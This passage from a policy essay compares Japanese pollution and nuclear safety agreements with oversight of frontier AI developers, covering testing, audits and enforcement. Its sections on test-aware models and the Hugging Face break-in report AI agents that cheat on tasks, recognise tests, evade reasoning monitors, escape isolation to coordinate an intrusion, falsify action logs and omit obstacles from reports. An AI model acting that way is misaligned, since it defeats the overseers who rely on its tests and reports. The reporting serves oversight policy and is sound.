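At Project XL's cost per agreement, agreements with ten frontier developers would cost about $4.6 million in 1990s dollars, or roughly $9 million now. If each one took ten times as much work, the total would still be under $100 million, less than a single frontier system costs. So money is not much of an obstacle, and a government would not have to offer a developer generous concessions just to make up for its legal bills. Japan's local governments were signing well over a thousand agreements a year.

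Time is a bigger problem. A one-year negotiation, reasonable for a steelworks, would outlast several generations of models. This is a reason to negotiate a single procedure for testing, notice and reporting that covers all of a developer's future models. Few officials understand frontier models well enough to argue about them, and the same few would have to conduct all ten negotiations. The complaint about uncoordinated EPA offices may also apply, since the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies, the White House and several states already deal with developers separately.

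With so few firms, each agreement also affects competition between them. In Krupnick and colleagues' model, two firms share a market and the regulator gives one of them cheaper terms. That firm takes customers from its rival, and society can end up worse off if the favored firm was the less efficient of the two. For AI, the worry would be that the favored firm is less careful. If officials accept soft terms from the developer that bargains hardest, they help it win business from developers that accepted strict terms.

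Project XL relieved companies of rules they disliked, so other firms had reason to want the same deal. A safety agreement with an AI developer would mostly add duties, so the developer's rivals would prefer to be left out, and the government would have to press each of them in turn to sign.

### Clauses that keep terms up to date

Good terms can become outdated as technology improves. Many Japanese agreements address this with renegotiation clauses, which Ridgley describes as requiring a company to use the most recent control technology. As equipment gets better or cheaper, the company's obligations increase without a new political fight. The clauses also suit what Ridgley notes is a Japanese habit of treating any contract as tentative and open to revision through consultation.

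Companies see the risk in such an open-ended promise. Tokyo Electric's talks over Tsurumi stalled on this clause in 1965. Fukui prefecture's standard safety agreement for nuclear plants has a softer version, which requires the operator to work actively on developing and introducing new technology and improving its facilities. An operator could meet that requirement with a modest research budget.

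A clause might require an AI developer to adopt, within a fixed time, any safeguard that other frontier developers already use successfully. Someone would have to decide what counts as successful, and a safeguard that suits one company's models may not suit another's. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, relies on regular review. Its signatories must send regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, and update it whenever they have reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds.

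Other clauses require the company to ask before it changes the plant. Yokohama obtained such a clause from Tokyo Electric in 1965. Fukui's agreement requires the operator to get prior consent from the prefecture and the host town for land use, cooling water and construction plans when it adds a reactor, and again before any important change to an existing one. Because the authority can bargain again each time the company wants something new, it doesn't have to foresee every development when it signs.

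### Local consent to restart nuclear reactors

Japan's nuclear safety agreements are the most developed use of prior consent, and they matter more now than when most operators signed them. All the country's reactors shut down after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and operators wanting to restart them had to meet new national standards. By law, only the national Nuclear Regulation Authority has to approve a restart, and lawyers for Jichiroren, a union of local government workers, confirmed in a 2018 opinion that no statute requires local consent. Operators still seek it because of the agreements and long practice.

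The Sendai plant in Kagoshima prefecture, in the far south-west, is an example. The Nuclear Regulation Authority has published the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 July 2013 | Kyushu Electric applies to the regulator, and on the same day opens prior consultation with the prefecture and the host city under its safety agreement |
| 10 September 2014 | The regulator approves the changes to the plant |
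| 12 September 2014 | The industry minister writes to the governor asking for understanding of the policy of restarting reactors |
| 28 October 2014 | The city assembly and the mayor accept the restart |
| 3 November 2014 | The minister visits the governor and the prefectural assembly's leaders |
| 7 November 2014 | The prefectural assembly and the governor accept |
| 11 August 2015 | The plant restarts |

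The regulator's technical review took fourteen months, and local consent followed within two months. The national government lobbied for that consent, and local politicians did not have to judge the engineering themselves because the regulator had already done so.

#### The Tokai agreement

Until 2018, operators gave a right of consent only to the prefecture and municipality that hosted the plant. Towns just across the boundary could expect notice of an accident but had no say over a restart. On 29 March 2018, Japan Atomic Power signed a new agreement for its Tokai No. 2 plant, north-east of Tokyo, that extended the right to the five cities around the host village of Tokai, including Mito, the prefectural capital.

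Under the main article, headed "substantive prior consent" and quoted in a campaign group's summary, the municipalities may raise opinions and demand answers when the company wants to restart the reactor or extend its life, and the company must reply. They may also inspect the site, discuss the matter in a joint council and demand extra safety measures, to which the company must respond appropriately. The six municipalities have equal rights, and the group reads the agreement as blocking a restart until all of them are satisfied.

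The Japan Times (2018) reported the same understanding, that the company would not restart the plant if any municipality objected. It also noted that such agreements are not legally binding and that other power companies wanted to avoid a precedent. According to the union's lawyers, a vice-president of Japan Atomic Power later said that the municipalities had no veto, then withdrew the remark. The word "substantive" is somewhat ambiguous and could support either reading.

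Adding parties makes consent harder to get. If each of six municipalities had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, there would be about a 53% chance that all six would agree. In August 2025 Tokai No. 2 had regulatory approval but had still not restarted, according to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*. The agreement isn't the only reason, as a district court barred the plant from operating in 2021 because of inadequate evacuation plans.

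#### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

The largest recent test was at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata prefecture, the world's biggest nuclear plant. Its owner, Tepco, also ran the plant at Fukushima. In late 2025 Niigata's governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, consented to a restart, citing the national government's energy policy and the weak power supply in eastern Japan. World Nuclear News' *Niigata governor consents to restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors* reports that he also asked the government to take seven steps for the safety of the plant and nearby residents.

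The prefectural assembly then passed a budget with money for the restart, and formal consent came a day later. Hanazumi called it "a heavy and difficult decision", according to The Pioneer's *Japan wins local consent to restart World's largest nuclear plant*. Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that a reactor there had resumed operations by June 2026. The governor used his consent partly to get promises from the national government, which wanted the restart at least as much as the company did.

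### Asking before releasing a model

An AI developer could promise to seek a public authority's consent before releasing a model, but none of the published agreements with developers includes such a promise. The Tokai procedure is probably a better pattern than a bare veto, because it requires an exchange before the decision. Under a similar procedure, government testers could ask questions about a new model, receive answers, examine the model themselves and ask for further safeguards before agreeing or refusing.

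A reactor's neighbours are fairly clearly the people to ask about it, but an AI model has no neighbours, which suggests asking a national body instead. That body would also have to do the technical work that Japanese mayors leave to the regulator. CAISI already tests models, but it has no announced power to hold back a model's release.

A two-month wait did not put Kyushu Electric behind a rival, but it would do more harm to an AI developer that releases models every few months. Developers might accept a fixed period, after which they could go ahead if the authority had not objected. A deadline like that would usually favour the company, because it would have more staff than the authority.

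The consent would also matter more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, much as an operator can shut down a reactor.

Release may be too late for an authority to have its first say. Fukui's agreement gives the prefecture a say over construction plans, years before a reactor starts. A developer may use a powerful model inside the company for months before the public sees it, and California's Senate Bill 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. To match Fukui, an authority would need a say before the developer began a large training run, when there is no model to test and the evidence is mostly forecasts.

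Japanese operators honour agreements that many lawyers regard as unenforceable, partly because they must remain beside the same towns for decades. AI developers have no comparable tie to a town, but they will keep needing the federal government's goodwill. If VandeHei is right that the administration has already pulled back several models, the government has something like an unwritten consent requirement.

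### Frameworks that developers rewrite alone

California's memorandum with OpenAI stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it. A safety framework has no second party, so the developer decides what its updates contain. All twelve frameworks covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for updates.

Companies have used this freedom often. In April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The first version had also tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce this publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

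In May 2025, Anthropic revised its framework about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its stricter security standard. The revision narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its framework that September to cover harmful manipulation.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment in earlier versions to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. A footnote in version 2 had already said that the company might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic argued that pausing on its own would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on. That argument may be right, but a firm under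 competitive pressure would make it even if it were wrong. If the commitment had been a term in an agreement, Anthropic would have had to persuade the other party before dropping it.

Zhu's finding that three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment suggests this was part of a pattern. Some changes are still reasonable, because developers wrote the first thresholds when they knew much less about their models. If both sides had to consent to changes, one that preferred a bad test could keep it in place for years. A government could also refuse a sensible correction to extract an unrelated concession.

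Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer may change its framework without approval, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

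## How compliance is checked

A firm can break an agreement quietly, so the authority that signed it needs a way to find out. At Isogo, Yokohama could check the measurements that EPDC had to report against the findings of the city's own inspectors and air surveys.

### Checking a chimney

The 500 ppm limit at Isogo applied at all times, but an inspector who visits once a month can't tell what a chimney emits on the other days. An instrument inside the chimney can take continuous readings, which the plant can send straight to a city office.

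Fuel records offer a second check, because the sulphur in the smoke comes from the fuel. A tonne of coal with 0.3% sulphur contains 3 kg of it, which can form at most about 6 kg of sulphur dioxide. Fujikura put the sulphur dioxide in flue gas from such coal at about 250 ppm, so coal with more than about 0.6% sulphur would have taken the station over its limit. An inspector who knew what coal the station had bought could tell whether its reported readings were plausible.

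Local governments could also enter a plant and test it when they suspected pollution. Azhar attributes this more to administrative guidance than to statute, and one operator still refused exhaust tests. Some agreements also admitted residents' representatives, who lived close enough to notice smoke or smells between official visits.

Cities could manage all this because, as in Himeji, a few large plants caused most of the pollution. Companies and cities could also agree on what a reading meant, and the instruments measured the same gas that harmed people's lungs.

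Being able to measure a pollutant doesn't help if nobody is free to measure it and publish the result. In the 1950s and 1960s the Chisso chemical company poisoned people around Minamata, in south-western Japan, with mercury, which a laboratory can detect. Azhar describes how the company at first denied responsibility, scientific evidence was suppressed and the research institutions involved lost government funding. The victims obtained redress only after other pollution lawsuits and national press coverage had added to the pressure.

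### What there is to check at an AI developer

A checker would have to examine several things, because no single instrument can measure an AI model's compliance the way one can measure sulphur dioxide emissions. The checker would need the developer's help with most of these checks.

| Subject | What a checker could examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How a version without safeguards performs on hard, dangerous tasks | A low score may only reflect weak testing |
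| Safeguards | Attempts to get dangerous help from the version customers will use | Testers can't try every approach |
| Security | Access controls, logs and staged attempts to steal the model | The company has to let outsiders probe its systems |
| Internal use | Logs of what staff and AI agents do with unreleased models | The company holds the logs, which can be enormous |
| Procedures | Dated test reports, minutes and approvals | Paperwork can prove that a review took place without proving that it was any good |

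Outside testers have so far concentrated on capabilities and safeguards. For example, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI. SecureBio received OpenAI's new model on 26 October and tested one version with all the biological safeguards removed, one with only the external filters switched off, and others with the full protection customers would get.

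On 30 October, SecureBio reported that the version without filters refused only 2.1% of requests on a test of whether a model will help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in the same test. OpenAI then supplied a new version that also refused every request. The versions with full protection had refused every request throughout, so the fault was in a back-up layer, but protection against a user who got past the filters would have depended on that layer.

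SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. Testing led to improvements in the model in about three weeks. Improving products is also a goal of CAISSI's agreements. SecureBio had no power to stop the release, and nothing in its account suggests that OpenAI had to make those improvements.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also got a version with safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI notes that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. Capability tests and safeguard tests therefore measure different things, and an agreement would need to require both.

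Even a capability score can be hard to interpret. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on software tasks. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version of it without safeguards, and access to its raw written reasoning. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

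The result then depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if the cheated tasks count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and about 63% if the tester leaves them out. A government that wrote "no more than 60%" into an agreement would have to specify how to count cheated tasks.

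Outsiders can't always judge compliance from a developer's own report. Developers publish a system card with each major model, which describes the tests they ran. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about one internal test of how often the model makes things up, and left out even the number of questions. Readers need that number to know how precise the result is. If a model gets 5% of 100 questions wrong, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, but with 10,000 questions it is less than half a point.

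### Rules for the auditors

Auditors check more than testers do, including security, internal use and whether the company followed its own procedures. The White House accord doesn't specify what its external auditors must see, though Amodei's proposal for mandatory audits would presumably have to. The six-monthly reports under the EU's Code of Practice at least give officials a document they can ask about.

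Evaluators have begun to write standards for themselves. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, and reviews its own work against that standard in its full technical report. SecureBio also kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public summary. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the summary page. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect secrets, but readers can't know what a less forthcoming evaluator might have agreed to leave out. A government could fix this in an agreement by letting the company remove trade secrets while the evaluator keeps the final say on conclusions.

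### Models that recognise tests

A clean test result also doesn't show that a model will always refuse. A model that gave dangerous help in 1% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 varied attempts by a tester. If users made a million such attempts, about 10,000 would succeed.

That calculation assumes the model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere, and this assumption is becoming less reliable. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". OpenAI uses a broader term, "metagaming", for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it was given.

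*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, which is a problem if developers use such models to write up safety tests. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and follows these documents closely, expects that without a change of course, future versions will always know when someone is testing them. The trend supports this forecast.

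A model's awareness that it is being tested can change the result. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

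Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated on most of the other traps in peralice's benchmark, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have flaws. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, an auditor who relied on the traps would have judged the model too favourably.

A factory can cheat in the same way by burning cleaner fuel on inspection day, which continuous readings and fuel records can reveal. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to watch what a model does in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also forecasts misbehaviour using simulated internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. To repeat this, an outside checker would need the company's records of real use, which contain trade secrets and, for public models,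 customers' conversations.

### CAISSI's staff and its independence

The US government's own tester is CAISSI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then.

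CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million is small for investigating AI incidents. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which would be 4% of that budget. OpenAI supplied the computing free. An agency with too little money would depend on similar gifts from the companies it was checking. OpenAI has itself urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

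CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why. The Associated Press compares this with American car safety testing, where government researchers crash the cars themselves, analyse the data and share it with the public.

The agency's place in government has changed as well. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISSI six months earlier. On 8 November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials who asked for anonymity, reported that the administration had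 recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the agency.

Critics worry that officials might alter or tone down findings in deference to the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the agency more prominence and perhaps more money. If both happen, the agency might become a better tester for the government but less useful to everyone else, because it would have less freedom to publish.

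Yokohama's inspectors also worked for the mayor who had negotiated the terms, so political control of the inspectors isn't unusual in itself. But Yokohama's residents could see the smoke, and academics outside the city government had studied the site. Outsiders can't observe an unreleased AI model in the same way. If CAISI doesn't publish, they have to rely on what the companies and the White House choose to release, and the White House has a political interest in seeing its accord with the developers succeed.

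### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented outside check on an AI developer followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine what had happened. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

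OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and let them talk with nine of its researchers. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. The original plan was for two days on site, and OpenAI had at first selected only about 285 records. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and provided the rest.

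With that access, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was automatically scored, which would help them cheat, and that they had recognised the attack as outside their task. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol for nearly all the rest. To check whether its evidence was complete, METR took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agents that had written them. From this it estimated that the agents in its data were behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

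In at least 96 of the records, about 7%, agents had falsified part of the log of their actions. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not exclude subtler ones. An agreement that relies on logs would therefore need to require that they be kept where the agents can't reach them.

METR could not study everything it thought an investigation should cover. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR and OpenAI agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

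METR's team also had far too much to read, so it gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The copies produced over a thousand pages, made mistakes that METR sometimes took a while to notice, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign of deception by the copies but was not confident that it would have detected it.

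OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the free computing. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. A regulator with a right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

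According to The Decoder, METR had already proposed that a fuller investigation should examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, compared with the six days it had.

A government could negotiate those terms before an incident. The Isogo conditions allowed the city to investigate when it thought this necessary. A similar clause could require an AI developer to preserve the records, let the authority choose the dates and questions, and set a deadline for access.

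### Commitments that anyone can check, and the others

Some commitments need almost no expertise to check. Whether each signatory of the White House accord has hired an auditor by 31 December is a yes-or-no question, and California's attorney general will know whether OpenAI gave 21 days' notice of a change of control. These terms are useful because a company can't easily dispute whether it has kept them. But a company could keep all of them and still release a dangerous model, since the auditor might do poor work or its report might go unread.

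A promise to keep the risk of a catastrophe low is among the hardest to check. If a developer's models had a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, there would still be about an 82% chance of ten years without one. If the yearly chance were 0.2%, that would rise to about 98%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore hardly help an official tell which developer had been more careful.

Test results fall between the two. An agreement could require a model to refuse every request on a named test with its external filters switched off, much as EPDC had to stay under 500 ppm. SecureBio's work shows that an outsider can check this in a few days. But a developer could train its model on similar questions until it passed, without making it much safer in general. The tester would need to keep some questions secret, replace them regularly, and disguise the test well enough that the model didn't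 recognise it.

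## What happens when a firm breaks its promise

An inspector who catches a firm breaking its promise achieves little unless the firm then loses something. A firm has reason to keep a promise when:

gain from breach < (chance of detection × penalty) + expected loss in the relationship

The last term covers whatever the firm expects to lose in later dealings with the other side, such as a permit it wants next year or its neighbours' goodwill. That loss also depends on somebody finding out about the breach.

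Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory could save 30 by burning dirtier fuel than it agreed to. The city has a 20% chance of noticing, and the agreement sets a fine of 50. The factory would pay an average fine of 10 and save 30, so it cheats. The city could prevent this by raising the fine above 150 or by checking often enough to raise its chance of noticing above 60%. But if the factory also wants planning consent worth 200 to it, and would lose it if caught, its expected loss rises from 10 to 50, and it burns the agreed fuel.

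A penalty can deter a company less than its stated size suggests. A company can't pay more than it owns, which matters if a breach could cause a disaster. It will also take a penalty less seriously if it doubts that the authority would impose it.

### Three views of the Japanese agreements

Japanese cities relied mainly on their relationships with companies to enforce pollution control agreements. Ridgley found few court cases about these agreements, because companies mostly kept them. She quotes a 1964 Japanese report on administrative procedure, which said people feared that "some disadvantage might be imposed on them tomorrow" if they fought officials today. A company that thought a city's demands were unreasonable was more likely to ask a politician for a favour, or to seek support from its employees and other local businesses, than to go to court.

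With so few cases, lawyers disagreed about what the agreements were, and Ridgley sets out three views. In the first view, an agreement is a social understanding that makes public how a plant and its neighbours depend on each other but gives neither side legal rights. Ridgley quotes the legal scholar Eckard Rehbinder, who described such an agreement as a local "social contract" that makes the operator a member of the community.

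On the second view, an agreement is a company's written response to administrative guidance, so the company could stop following it and risk action by the officials. On the third view, the agreement is a contract that either side can take to court.

Ridgley suggests that the answer may depend on who signs. An agreement between a company and its neighbours looks much like a private contract, while one between a company and the prefecture that already regulates it looks more like a permit condition. Under the first two views, the penalty in the formula is zero, so only fear of damaging the relationship can keep the firm to its promise.

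Japanese lawyers now mostly accept the third view. The Tatsumi Law Institute, which prepares students for the bar exam, classifies pollution control agreements as administrative contracts. These agreements need no statute behind them because both sides consent, though general principles such as equal treatment and proportionality still limit what an authority can demand. A party that wants to challenge an agreement normally brings an ordinary civil suit.

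### The operator that refused exhaust tests

A company that wanted to build an industrial waste plant in a town in Niigata prefecture promised the town in writing not to treat waste from other prefectures, and signed a pollution control agreement. It later brought in waste from other prefectures and refused to cooperate when the town wanted to test its exhaust gases. The town sued, and the trial court ruled in its favor on every point. The court ordered the company to stop treating outside waste, let the town take measurements on the site, and pay for them.

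The company appealed to the Tokyo High Court, arguing that both documents were gentlemen's agreements, morally binding but not enforceable in court. The judges rejected this in a few lines of their judgment, which the Courts of Japan have put online. They found that the town had wanted measures that would actually prevent pollution, and that there was no evidence that the two sides had understood the documents to be a gentlemen's agreement.

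The company made other arguments that any firm with a tailored agreement might try. It said the town had used threats to extract the undertaking while the company's building application was pending. The judges held that a town may ask for concessions at such a time if its demands are reasonable and it does not use improper coercion, and they found none here. The company also said it had mistakenly thought its permit depended on the undertaking. The judges replied that the law on this was clear, so the mistake was grossly negligent.

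Finally, the company complained that the town had not asked the same of other waste companies. The judges said this alone did not make the promise void. They accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether banning outside waste was good for the country as a whole, but regarded that as the town's policy choice.

### The landfill that stayed open

The second case went to the Supreme Court. In July 1995 the operator of an industrial landfill in Fukuma, a town in Fukuoka prefecture, agreed with the town to stop using the site by 31 December 2003, or earlier if it filled up. The operator wanted the governor's permission to expand, and the prefecture's procedure called for an agreement with the town first. The governor approved the expansion that October. A new agreement in 1998 kept the same end date. When the date passed, the operator kept using the site, and the town sued. The trial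 court ordered the operator to stop.

The operator appealed to the Fukuoka High Court, whose full judgment the Courts of Japan have also published. The operator first argued that the town had no right to sue. In 2002 the Supreme Court had stopped a city from suing to enforce an order made under its own ordinance, on the ground that courts exist to protect a party's own rights. The High Court judges thought Fukuma's position was different because the town was enforcing a contract.

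They nevertheless refused to enforce the end date. In their view, the agreement was meant to protect local living conditions while the landfill was in use. A closing date in effect set an expiry date for the governor's permit, which only the governor could do. They also found that the operator had no choice but to accept the date, since it needed the agreement to get its permit. They called the operator's change of position regrettable and suggested that the town ask the governor to revoke the permit.

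On 10 July 2009 the Supreme Court overturned that decision. It reasoned that a permit allows an operator to run a landfill but does not oblige it to continue. Under the waste law, an operator that wants to close only has to notify the governor. An operator is therefore free to promise someone else that it will close, and closing while its permit is still valid does not break the waste law. The court sent the case back to the High Court to decide the remaining issues, chiefly whether the clause was contrary to public policy.

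The ruling was about a promise that the waste law left the operator free to make, so it does not help a town whose clause conflicts with a statute. Calling the operator "free" is also hard to reconcile with the High Court's finding that it had no real choice. The contract gave the town its own remedy but did not strengthen the regulator's. According to a commentary by the Tatsumi Law Institute, the governor could not have revoked the permit over the breach, because the operator had broken its agreement with the town and not the waste law.

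The remedy was also slow. The operator was still bringing in waste when the High Court ruled, and the case was going back for another hearing five and a half years after the agreed closing date.

Courts can now enforce a specific promise in a pollution control agreement, such as a closing date or a right to take measurements. A clause such as Fukui's, which requires a nuclear operator to work actively on new technology, is still fairly described as unenforceable. Some economists still describe pollution control agreements in general that way, which was fair when there were hardly any cases.

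### Penalties written into the agreement

An authority can avoid some of the delay by putting the penalty into the agreement, as some Japanese agreements do with plant closures, water cut-offs and notices in newspapers. The harshest penalty may not be the most effective. If a factory closed, the city would lose jobs and tax income, so the company may doubt that the city would close it. If a shutdown would cost the company 1,000 but the company sees only a one-in-fifty chance of it, the threat deters the company no more than a fine of 20 that it was sure to pay.

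Cutting off water is also legally risky. In 1989 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the criminal conviction of a mayor of Musashino, a city in western Tokyo, who had refused to supply water to an apartment developer that ignored the city's guidance. A company that had signed a clause about its water would have a weaker case than that developer, which had promised the city nothing, but a cautious mayor might still hesitate to cut it off.

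Publication costs the city almost nothing, so the threat is easy to believe. Ridgley explains that it hurt Japanese companies because they needed a good name to recruit employees for life and to do business through informal agreements. An AI developer also depends on its reputation with customers and recruits. But a government can use this penalty only if it is willing to publish, and CAISSI has stopped releasing its reports on particular AI systems.

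At Isogo the city could also do the work itself and bill EPDC, which would fix the problem as well as punish the company. A city can do this with a broken dust collector, but no government agency could go into a developer's laboratory and retrain its model.

### Who can enforce OpenAI's memorandum

OpenAI would struggle to argue that its deal with California is only a gentlemen's agreement, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the words "It is therefore agreed" above its terms and names a court for disputes. By contrast, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* disclaims legal force, which settles in advance the question that the Tokyo judges had to decide.

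OpenAI and the attorney general are the only parties to the California agreement, and its terms apply only to them. Outside critics can report on OpenAI's compliance, as Not For Private Gain does, but they would have great difficulty suing over it. If the attorney general lost interest, or lost an election to someone friendlier to the company, nobody would enforce the terms.

An attorney general who went to court would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to do what it promised, because the memorandum sets no fine and the state could rarely prove a financial loss. This works for terms that a judge can easily turn into an order, such as OpenAI's promise to appoint a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026.

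Other terms would be much harder to enforce. The promise about risks to teenagers is so vague that a judge could do little to enforce it. The promise to stay in California is subject to the board's ability to advance the mission and to the directors' duties under Delaware law. To enforce the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions, the state would have to prove what the directors were thinking, and few would write down that they had put shareholders first.

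If the corporation ignored the safety committee, the nonprofit would be the obvious party to sue under their contract, but the two boards have almost the same members. The attorney general could still intervene as supervisor of charities, with or without the memorandum.

He could also try to reopen the restructuring if OpenAI had misled him. But undoing the restructuring after investors had relied on it would be as drastic as closing a steelworks, and OpenAI may think that about as unlikely to happen.

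### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the corporation. It relies on two general rules. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

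Neither claim depends on the memorandum, and Bonta sets out his case in the opening paragraphs without mentioning it. The general rules gave him options that the memorandum did not, including civil penalties. The memorandum didn't stop him from bringing the claims, because he had reserved all his other rights when he signed it.

OpenAI's promises still matter to the case as evidence. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, broke its internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI, which had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing,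 admitted to investigators that there were more than 80.

The memorandum already obliged OpenAI to keep Bonta informed, but he used a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to investigate the break-in. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced it. He complains that OpenAI replied with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, a general duty to keep the state informed is not much use when disclosure could hurt the company.

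OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint about being singled out resembles the Niigata waste company's, and it has some basis. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems after the companies accidentally left them without proper isolation, though it considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

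Bonta is asking for orders that OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, for restitution, and for any profits from the violations. He also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what counts as one violation. Eighty incidents, counted once against each of two defendants, would cost OpenAI $400,000, too little to deter anyone in this industry. But California courts can also count each misleading communication. An appeal court did so in 2022 when it approved a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

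Court orders could matter more than the money. An order on how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests would be a rule for one firm, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed. But Bonta first has to prove his allegations or use them to reach a settlement.

### Broken pledges as deception

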